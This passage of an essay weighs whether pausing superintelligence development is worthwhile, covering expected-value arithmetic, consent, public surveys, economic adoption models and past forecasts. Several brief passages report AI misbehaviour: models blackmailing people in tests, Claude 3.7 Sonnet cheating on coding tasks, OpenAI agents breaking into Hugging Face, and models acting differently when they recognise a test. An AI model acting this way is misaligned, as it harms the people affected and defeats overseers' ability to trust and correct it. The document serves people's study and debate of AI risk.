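*Pausing AI is positive expected value*, a post on LessWrong, uses the size of the future in a simple calculation. Its author compares building superintelligence by 2034 with waiting until 2100, and assumes that the wait raises the chance of success from 50% to 70%. Success is worth $10²⁶, about as much as the yearly output of a trillion Earths. Failure costs $10¹⁸, the value of a trillion future lives at a million dollars each. The author subtracts $10²⁴ for the people who would die or suffer during the 66-year wait. The expected values are then about

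launch in 2034: 0.5 × $10²⁶ = $5 × 10²⁵

launch in 2100: 0.7 × $10²⁶ = $7 × 10²⁵

The deaths and suffering hardly affect the result because the author counts them as a loss of only 1% of the value of a successful future, so waiting would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of success only from 50% to 51%. One commenter objected that even paperclip-making AIs might have some value, but waiting would still be better unless a failed launch produced a future worth at least 95% as much as a successful one.

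If only existing people count, the conclusion reverses. Only about 12% of them would survive a 66-year wait. If a successful launch let people live 1,400 years, as Bostrom assumes, launching in 2034 would give them an expected 700 years. Waiting until 2100 would give them about 150, mostly because a few would live to see a successful launch. If superintelligence did not defeat ageing and gave people only 60 years instead of 40, waiting would be better, because an early launch would lower their expected years to 30.

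A shorter pause can pass the test even with the long lives. If ten years of research raised the chance of success from 50% to 70%, expected life would be about 900 years. Waiting would still be worthwhile if that improvement took up to about 28 years.

If future people count equally, even the pause until 2100 is better than an early launch as long as success would lead to more than about 16 billion further lives of the same length and quality. That is only about twice the number of people alive today, so the case for the pause does not depend on an astronomical number of future people.

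*Guys I might be an e acc*, another LessWrong post, uses ordinary numbers and is more sceptical of a pause. ("E/acc" is short for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress.) The author assumes that AGI is 40 years away and will stop people dying if it goes well, and that a ten-year pause would halve the chance that it kills everyone, from 10% to 5%. The pause would then save an expected 400 million lives. But 60 million people would die in each year of the pause, or 600 million in total, so it would lead to 200 million more expected deaths than it prevents.

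The author then asks how much humanity's continued existence is worth apart from the people who would die. If everyone stopped having biological children in 200 years but lived happily until the end, the author would put only a hundredth as much effort into preventing this as into preventing 200 million deaths. On that valuation, the pause is a mistake, but it would be worthwhile for anyone who valued humanity's future at more than 4 billion lives (200 million ÷ 0.05).

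One reader found a flaw in the author's method of counting deaths. If AGI were certain to kill everyone and a pause delayed it by ten years, the method would count 600 million extra deaths and no benefit, even though eight billion people would together gain up to 80 billion years of life.

### Dividing confidence between the two views

Many people find both moral views partly convincing. One way to decide is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts and multiply the value at stake under each view by one's confidence in that view. For example, someone who is 10% confident in the impersonal view, and thinks the future is worth ten times as much as everyone now alive under that view, would give future generations a total weight of 1, the same as the living.

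Let w be that weight. Another year of waiting is worthwhile when

fall in AI risk × (1 + w) > 0.76% + 0.09% × (1 + w)

The 0.76% is the yearly death rate, and the 0.09% is the yearly risk of other catastrophes implied by Ord's estimates. The table applies this rule to a launch that would carry a 20% risk of extinction if it happened today, assuming that superintelligence would end ordinary deaths and the other risks.

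| Weight of future generations (w) | Wait if research removes 10% of the risk a year | Wait if it removes 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 years | Launch now |
| 1 | 14 years | Launch now |
| 10 | 24 years | 23 years |
| 100 | 29 years | 71 years |
| 1 million | 29 years | 79 years |

Increasing the weight on future generations from 100 to a million makes little difference, because other dangers threaten them too. Even someone who cared only about future generations would launch within 30 years if safety research were fairly fast. Ten million years is the longest delay that a cut of one percentage point in risk could justify, not a recommended wait. The two moral views disagree far more when safety research is slow, because the person-affecting view then favours launching at once, while the impersonal view favours waiting most of a century.

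The multiplication method lets very large numbers override a person's other moral beliefs. Someone who had 1% confidence in the impersonal view, and thought that on this view the future was worth 10,000 times as much as the living, would give the future a weight of 100 and wait nearly as long as a complete longtermist. The method also assumes that the value of a life on one view can be compared with its value on the other, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do this.

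A person could instead follow whichever view they find more likely. But then a small change in belief that took their confidence in the impersonal view past 50% would move the answer in the middle column from 8 years to 29.

Bostrom has suggested imagining a "moral parliament" in which each view has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain over what to do. The delegates for the living could accept a longer wait in return for more spending on existing treatments, faster trials and narrow medical AI. The delegates for future generations would give up little by agreeing, since these measures would help people survive the wait without bringing superintelligence closer.

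## Who may accept this risk on everyone's behalf?

Even if launching superintelligence would raise average life expectancy, whoever orders the launch still needs the right to do so. In surgery, the comparison Bostrom prefers, the patient makes the decision and is the only person who can die from it. A failed launch would also kill people who had refused the risk, people who had never heard of it, and children too young to have a view.

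Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that Bostrom's analysis ignores what the patient wants and treats the timing of the operation as a decision for a planner who maximises healthy years of life. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably has the final say, and that working out the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it. He expected the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, and thought the practical question was how people with some influence could nudge the outcome.

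His reply defends the calculation better than it defends the analogy. A surgeon can explain the odds to help a patient choose, but operating without asking because the odds are good is a crime, even if the patient recovers.

### Häggström's objection

The mathematician Olle Häggström complains in "Full speed ahead!" that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". His earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing the driver, you and your two closest relatives. Häggström compares this with Sam Altman's decision to release a new AI model. A new model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might endanger eight billion lives instead of four, nobody knows the probability, and Altman has not asked for permission. Häggström therefore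 thinks Altman has an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

Almost any passenger would refuse the risk because saving five minutes is such a small benefit. If one of the relatives were dying and the hospital lay across the bridge, some families would accept it. The example is therefore better evidence that the driver must ask the passengers than that the risk must always be refused.

Häggström concedes that the medical rule of informed consent does not fit large projects. If everyone had a veto, one person could stop any technology that affects the whole world. Without a veto, some people face a risk they have rejected, and Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks this should not be called informed consent. Häggström instead asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it.

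In "Full speed ahead!", Häggström proposes a more definite minimum, consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". If that means two-thirds, about 5.5 billion people would have to agree, and up to 2.7 billion could still face the risk against their will. No institution could hold such a vote today. An American election could give a launch some democratic backing, but Americans make up only about 4% of the people at risk.

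Voters would also need to know how many releases they were approving. Scott Aaronson said he might accept a 2% risk of catastrophe. Häggström points out that if 2% is acceptable for one model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's. After 35 such releases, humanity's chance of having survived would be below 50%.

### Everyday risks and the people who would die waiting

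People constantly expose one another to danger without asking. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker gives the examples of driving to work and passing on the flu. He argues that someone who objects to AI only because it might kill others would have to object to these too, so the debate has to be about how large the risk is.

Häggström agrees that tiny risks need no permission, because even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. But the risks in this debate are not tiny. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000, so a 10% risk of extinction is about 700 times the average person's yearly risk of dying on the roads. Societies have also agreed on rules for driving, including licences, speed limits and compulsory insurance.

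Supporters of faster AI can reply that nobody has asked dying people whether they consent to a pause. In the middle case above, a ten-year delay eventually leads to 104 million deaths. A rule that requires a worldwide majority for a launch but not for a pause makes waiting the default.

One reason to favour waiting is that people can end a pause they regret, although too late for those who have died, whereas extinction is permanent. Another is that the dying cannot take the risk for themselves alone. A terminally ill patient can sometimes try an unproven drug because the danger falls mainly on that patient, but any danger from a superintelligence would also fall on people who never agreed to it.

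### Does a pause harm people or fail to help them?

In the discussion of Bostrom's post, Matthew Barnett wrote that a pause in AI development would probably cause grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. A critic answered that slower progress only denies people a benefit. Barnett replied that if he had cancer, anyone who stopped a cure from reaching him in time would have harmed him. The critic countered that no patient could sue a scientist for retiring, and Barnett compared a pause to holding a surgeon at gunpoint while the patient dies.

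The critic agreed that the gunman harms the patient, but did not think force was the reason. A surgeon who walks out in the middle of an operation also harms the patient, without using force. If someone forced the scientist to retire, the critic thought the victim would be the scientist, not the patients the discovery might have saved. The difference seems to be whether the patient already has a claim to the help. Someone on the operating table does, but the critic thought people have no right to the results of scientists' work unless public money has already paid for it.

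Barnett considered lawsuits irrelevant, since a death matters whether or not anyone is liable for it. The critic accepted that the death is a harm, but blamed the disease rather than the regulator. Most people demand a stronger justification for a policy that harms people than for one that fails to save them, so the critic thought calling a pause harmful placed an unfair burden on its supporters.

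The surgeon example also leaves out everyone else in the hospital. Suppose the operation has a 10% chance of blowing up the building. A guard who stopped the surgeon would be using force to prevent a cure, but few people would accuse the guard of murder. Another commenter made a similar point, and Barnett agreed that his case depends largely on the risk being low.

People who think it is worse to cause a death than to allow one can include this in the calculation. If all deaths count equally, a ten-year pause in the middle case must cut the risk of extinction by 1.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. If a death caused by AI counts as five times as bad as one that the pause allows, a cut of 0.26 points is enough. If the pause is also considered to cause deaths rather than allow them, the required cut is again 1.3 points.

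### Who gains from haste and who from waiting

Suppose a launch today carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and five years of research would halve that risk. A successful launch gives everyone the same long life, so people who think only of themselves want the best chance of being alive afterwards. The table uses approximate death rates for American men.

| Age today | Chance of dying within five years | Alive after a launch today | Alive after a launch in five years |
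|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1% | 90% | 94% |
| 60 | 7% | 90% | 88% |
| 80 | 30% | 90% | 67% |

Waiting is better for the young man, worse for the old man, and makes little difference to the man of 60. In a village of 90 people aged 25 and ten aged 80, the vote would be nine to one for waiting. Waiting would also leave more people alive on average, because about 3.6 more of the young would survive and about 2.4 fewer of the old.

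The result can change if the village is prioritarian, meaning that it gives priority to people who are worse off. This is separate from diminishing marginal utility. In Bostrom's example, a rich person who needs a taxi and has no cash might benefit as much from $100 as a poor person would, but a prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor person. If the village counted each old person's survival as more than about 1.6 times as important as a young person's, it should launch at once.

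Bostrom expects the same priority to favour an earlier launch in the real world, even though poor countries have younger populations and young people can wait longer. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years shorter in the poorest countries than in the richest, so people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average, despite being younger.

This argument depends on the treatments reaching the people whose interests it invokes. One reader of Bostrom's post asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. The average person's life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to about one in 80,000. The case is extreme, but many poor people still die of diseases that cheap medicines can cure.

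Those who control a launch may gain more from it than most people would. Bostrom notes that the leading country's citizens might benefit most, and that people involved in a successful launch might win unusual profits and glory. A developer who weighs only private gains and losses could therefore accept a risk that a typical person would refuse.

### Is seventy years enough?

Old people are worse off than young people if we count the years they have left, which would give their interests more weight and favour developing AI sooner. But they have already lived longer, which would give the young priority and favour waiting.

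Bostrom rejects counting years already lived when comparing people's claims to a longer life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30. There is only one dose of a medicine that would let whoever takes it live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because they have lived less so far.

Comparing people by their whole lifespans gives priority to those who can expect the shortest total lives. Bostrom thinks that in rich countries these are people of about 80. Much older people have already outlived most of their generation, and younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. Since most people are younger than 80, this measure tends to favour older people and an earlier AI launch. The pattern is less clear in poor countries because infant mortality is high.

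Another possibility is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that about 70 years is enough for anyone and later years add little. This view would make the best launch date much later, because it removes most of the value of very long lives and gives priority to young people who have not yet had their 70 years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 37 of the 40 years before turning 70 without AI, and for all 40 after a successful launch. If only those years count, the break-even risk is 1 − 37 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. It rises to about 54% if life after the launch is twice as good.

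Bostrom thinks the full-cup view confuses age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with it. If medicine restored people's health and their friends were still alive, he sees no reason why their lives should lose value at 70. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Relatives and others who answered for the patients underestimated this reluctance, and patients still alive a year later were even less willing to give up time.

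The study is good evidence that many very old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence about whether they would risk death to live longer. Giving up one month in 12 reduces expected time alive by as much as an 8% risk of immediate death, so these patients might also refuse to take a large risk of death in return for better health. But the trade in the study offered only better health, while superintelligence would also offer them many extra years.

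### When everyone shares one fate

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability could also represent the expected fraction of people who die. Under that reading, the model's 97% result implies that it would be worth killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The reader who compared a risk to everyone with certain death for the same share of people was responding to this footnote, and expected nearly everyone to find the deal horrible, even if a lottery chose the victims and kept families together.

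The problem also arises beyond the simplest model. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's timing formula is when the risk reaches about 32%. If the same share of people were instead certain to die, about 2.6 billion people would be killed.

Bostrom distinguished deliberate killing from letting technology advance. He also replied that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, since some would get centuries of life and the rest would die. In the shared gamble, everyone lives or everyone dies. That could matter to people who value equality of outcomes, although in the bad case people would be equal only because they were all dead. Prioritarians cannot use this reply because they do not value equality for its own sake, yet Bostrom relies on their view when he argues for haste on behalf of the old and the poor.

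The reader preferred certain deaths to the shared gamble partly because survivors could have descendants. The general public may not share this preference. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber had about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States compare a catastrophe that killed everyone with one that killed 80% of humanity. Most did not think extinction was uniquely bad, apparently because they focused on the immediate deaths. More people thought it was uniquely bad when prompted to consider the long-term consequences.

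### What people say they want

Häggström believes a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. In one poll he cites, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter rules. According to Time magazine, 60% supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

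The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for restrictions, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Groups that want restrictions paid for both surveys, and respondents did not have to weigh safety against medical treatments they might miss. Someone who supports proof of safety in general might hesitate if told that the proof would take 20 years.

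British and American adults are also a small part of the world's population. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The question was about existing kinds of AI, not superintelligence, but the gap suggests that a worldwide vote might go differently from a Western one.

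Many people do not want the very long lives that account for most of the benefit in Bostrom's model. The Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) asked 2,012 American adults whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. 56% said no and 38% said yes, though 68% thought most other people would say yes. Two-thirds expected that only wealthy people would have access. Some respondents may have pictured extra decades of frailty, and healthy people might answer differently once they were ill.

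None of these surveys asked what risk of extinction people would accept in return for a longer life. Häggström guesses that if an average person were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would think the question absurd and would not name even 1%. Researchers could test his guess by adapting the standard gamble, a method in which health economists ask patients what risk of immediate death they would accept for a cure. The adapted question would ask about a risk that everyone shares.

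## Should hoped-for benefits and feared harms meet the same standard of evidence?

Each side in this debate accuses the other of believing things without evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* bases its prediction of extinction on parables and analogies rather than evidence. Barnett and his coauthors want a theory that also makes predictions about weaker AIs, so that people can test it now. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand proof from a real superintelligence.

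Yudkowsky and Soares give some examples in an online appendix, including AIs that blackmailed people in tests or cheated at coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that these faults are rare and recognisably human, while the book predicts alien motives. They say that fearing friendly AIs are hiding such motives is like suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. But people have no experience of superintelligence to draw on, as they do with colleagues.

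Häggström makes a similar complaint about an optimist, Amodei, who is sceptical of the theory that AIs with almost any goal would seek power, because he thinks people who do not build AI underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that Amodei should explain any reason he has to expect the errors to favour humanity. Amodei's forecast of a compressed 21st century is also a clean-sounding story, although Häggström does not accuse him of a double standard.

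Optimists and pessimists about AI seem to rely on evidence about equally. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down 1,943 conclusions from podcast interviews about AI into the premises behind them. On any given topic, both groups used much the same mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They rarely disagreed about present facts, and on extinction they mostly disagreed about forecasts and causal claims. The researchers did not judge whether the premises were true.

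### Doubting that superintelligence is possible

Some people doubt that anyone can build superintelligence at all. Let s be the chance that it is feasible. With p, B and L as in the original formula,

value of launching = s × [(1 − p) × B − p × L]

Suppose again that a safe launch adds 10 years of life and a failed one destroys 40. At a 10% risk of failure, launching gains an expected 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 years. If superintelligence has only a 1% chance of being feasible, that gain falls to 0.05 years, or about 18 days. At a 30% risk, launching loses an expected 5 years, or about 18 days after the same adjustment. Doubt about feasibility shrinks the expected benefits and harms by the same proportion, so it can't turn a net gain into a net loss.

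Doubting only the benefit or only the harm can change whether launching gains or loses years on average. At a 10% risk, if a safe launch has just a 40% chance of bringing the extra 10 years, the expected benefit falls from 9 years to 3.6, which is 0.4 years less than the expected loss. If the 30% risk is really 15%, launching gains 2.5 years on average instead of losing 5. Doubting only one side requires a reason specific to that side. For example, slow clinical trials could delay the cures without making the AI any safer.

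Feasibility also matters when a policy imposes a burden whether or not superintelligence is feasible. Suppose launching is worth 5 years of life to each person if superintelligence is feasible, and each person loses the equivalent of a month of life to the attempt to build it. The attempt is then worthwhile only if s, the probability that superintelligence is feasible, is above about 1.7%. Safety programmes face a similar test, because they cost money even if superintelligence never arrives.

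### Why large benefits and large dangers go together

Jones remarks that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same circumstances where it would raise living standards most. Both outcomes require an extremely capable AI, as Barnett and Piper also observed.

This connection affects the calculation. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak or strong:

| | Weak AI | Strong AI | Average |
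|---|---|---|---|
| Years gained if the launch is safe | 2 | 20 | 11 |
| Catastrophe probability | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Value of launching, in years | +2 | −4 | −1 |

Putting the average benefit and the average risk into the formula gives 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 40 = +0.8 years, which favors launching, but the correct average is −1 year. The mistake comes from combining the large benefits of strong AI with the low risk of weak AI. Whenever benefit and danger rise together and the loss from a catastrophe is fixed, using separate averages makes launching look better than it is.

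If people could find out which kind of AI they had before deciding, they would launch the weak one and refuse the strong one. They would gain one year on average, minus whatever they lost while finding out.

### Does irreversibility justify a stricter test for launching?

The best argument for unequal standards is irreversibility. Deaths during a delay are permanent too, but the survivors can still change course and get the cures later, while a failed launch would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

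The formula already allows for this. When B is 10 years and L is 40, the break-even risk is 20%, so people who oppose a launch need only show that the risk is above 20%, not that catastrophe is likely. A building manager who evacuates at a 5% chance of fire applies the same rule.

With other stakes, the burden of proof falls on opponents of acceleration. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, the break-even risk is 97%, so opponents would have to show that catastrophe was almost certain. In both cases, people should judge the evidence for p and B by the same standard and let the stakes determine how much risk to accept. Someone who includes extinction in L and also demands extra proof of safety because extinction is terrible counts the same loss twice.

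### Waiting while evidence comes in

Irreversibility gives people another reason to wait if they expect to learn more. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may prove harmful. If the harm appears, some industries will be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt the new technology when

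extra output now > μ × λ × η × future loss if the harm appears

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which a hidden harm is discovered, and η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back.

In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. The harm to an industry would be between one and five times the output it gets from the new technology. Each year without bad news makes the technology look safer, so μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The times given below for the first industries come from applying the paper's formula to this example.

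| Growth of the new technology | First industries adopt it | All industries have adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | After about 18 years | After about 40 years |
| 3.8% a year | After about 9 years | After almost 60 years |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology starts spreading sooner but takes longer to reach the most dangerous industries. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. If the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth becomes a reason to adopt it sooner.

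The 40 and 60 years are not estimates of how long to delay superintelligence. The model counts only output, so it leaves out people who would die of curable diseases while industries wait to adopt the technology. It also assumes that hidden harms are discovered at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting the least dangerous industries adopt the technology freely while the others wait. That could allow specialised medical AI early on, but a superintelligence might not stay within one industry.

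### What if people learn only by using AI?

If harms appear only in real use, the argument for delay can become an argument against it. Gans (2024) assumes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that wider use makes a hidden harm more likely to show. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, damage of 3. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first.

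If using AI brings a benefit of 1 and regulators see a 45% chance that it also causes a harm of 3, its expected value in the first period is 1 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.35. But full use reveals whether AI is harmful. There is a 55% chance that it is safe and people can keep using it, which adds 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. The total is about +0.15, so regulators should allow AI even though they expect a loss at first.

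This reasoning requires that people can stop using AI if it proves harmful. The table applies Gans's assumptions to these numbers and shows the best level of use in the first period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Use teaches nothing | Use reveals harm, and people can stop | Use reveals harm, but people cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Full | Full | 78% |
| 35% | None | Full | 46% |
| 45% | None | Full | None |

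When people cannot stop using AI, learning makes optimistic regulators more cautious and can persuade mildly pessimistic ones to try it on a limited scale. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend a similar compromise, in which regulators would determine whether a system needed limited testing, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

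Gans argues that laboratory tests can fail to show how society will react. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once millions use it. He is concerned with harms such as misinformation and job losses, and says that fears of catastrophe mostly concern AGI.

As Yampolskiy pointed out, nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe, so people can learn to avoid one by using AI only if smaller accidents come first. Barnett and colleagues expect them to, because they think AIs will spend a long time as powerful as a company like Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's behaviour while it is weak reveals little about what it will do once it can take over.

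Some accidents happen before release. The 2026 break-ins occurred during tests, so developers learned of that danger without selling the systems to the public, although outside organisations were still harmed.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

People learn about AI both by using it and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in a model where a firm can expand a technology but never reverse the expansion. The firm may know more than the regulator, and may also gain more from success or suffer less from failure than the public does.

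They propose an "adaptive speed limit". At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose itself given the evidence so far, and raises the cap if later evidence is reassuring. The firm may go more slowly than the cap allows, probably because it has seen something worrying or expects to learn something useful by waiting. Because the firm is keener on expansion than the public, whatever makes it hesitate is a good reason for the public to hesitate too.

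Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives the public a better guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the firm has learned or wants. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the limit later. The proof does not show where to set the limit for AI or how to enforce it.

One argument made in June 2026 was that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even without that incident, a good outcome would not have proved that the risk was worth taking, just as getting home safely does not prove that it was wise to drive drunk.

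### How past forecasts turned out

Past forecasts offer another way to compare the two sides. The table lists some of the better-known ones.

| Forecast | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Benefits** | |
| 2016: AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton says AI will outperform radiologists within five years and hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still train radiologists, many of whom use AI |
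| 2019: Elon Musk says more than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | Tesla opened its first small robotaxi service in 2025 |
| 2020: Andrew Hopkins, head of the drug company Exscientia, says AI could create all new drugs by the end of the decade | No drug that generative AI both discovered and designed has completed phase III |
| **Harms** | |
| 2013: Carl Frey and Michael Osborne say 47% of American jobs are at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two | American employment was higher ten years later, but the second decade is not over |
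| 2016: Amodei and colleagues warn that AIs may exploit flaws in the way people score them | They do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, regularly cheated on coding tasks |
| 2019: OpenAI withholds the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse | OpenAI released it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse |
| 2023: Amodei tells US senators that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out large biological attacks | Nobody has reported such an attack, but developers' assessments of their models have become more worrying |

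Forecasters on both sides tended to expect change too soon. The most successful warning in the table described a way AIs would cheat and gave no date. Barnett and colleagues accept this kind of cheating as a real risk because it already happens, but they see a huge gap between it and human extinction.

Some benefits arrived sooner than specialists expected. When AlphaFold 2 succeeded at predicting protein structures in 2020, John Moult, a founder of the contest it won, said he had wondered whether researchers would ever solve the problem.

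Pessimists have also made some good predictions about AI's capabilities. In 2022, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected more gradual progress, gave 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's judgement about capabilities, but not for his claims about AI's motives. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way.

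A table of famous forecasts cannot show whether hopeful forecasts or warnings are right more often, because people remember the most striking mistakes. Warnings can also prevent the harms they describe. If developers add safeguards because they fear biological attacks, and no attack follows, the warning looks wrong even if the safeguards worked. Hopeful forecasts attract money and researchers, which makes them more likely to come true.

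The most important forecasts on either side are not yet due. Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI arrives, which Häggström says Amodei expects in late 2026 at the earliest. The lack of cures so far is therefore not evidence against his forecast. Friendly chatbots are also weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect disaster only when AI can defeat humanity. If being untestable for now counts against the forecast of extinction, it also counts against the forecast of a compressed century. However, only the cures could later be confirmed, because nobody would survive extinction to confirm it.

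### The evidence each side lacks

Optimists have not yet shown that AI can get effective drugs for several diseases through all their trials much faster than usual. They also cannot cite a human trial in which a treatment found by AI slowed ageing, although most of the benefit in Bostrom's calculations comes from very long lives.

Pessimists need to show how often dangerous behaviour occurs outside specially designed tests, and whether it becomes more common as models improve. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as the company found and fixed problems. That is real evidence, but it comes from systems people could still correct. Häggström cites growing evidence that current models can sometimes recognise their situation, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

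Both sides could make their claims easier to check by publishing predictions about the next few generations of AI. Pessimists could name a safety method and the level of ability at which they expect it to fail. Optimists could name a disease, the year they expect an AI-discovered drug for it to pass phase III, and how many failures would change their minds.
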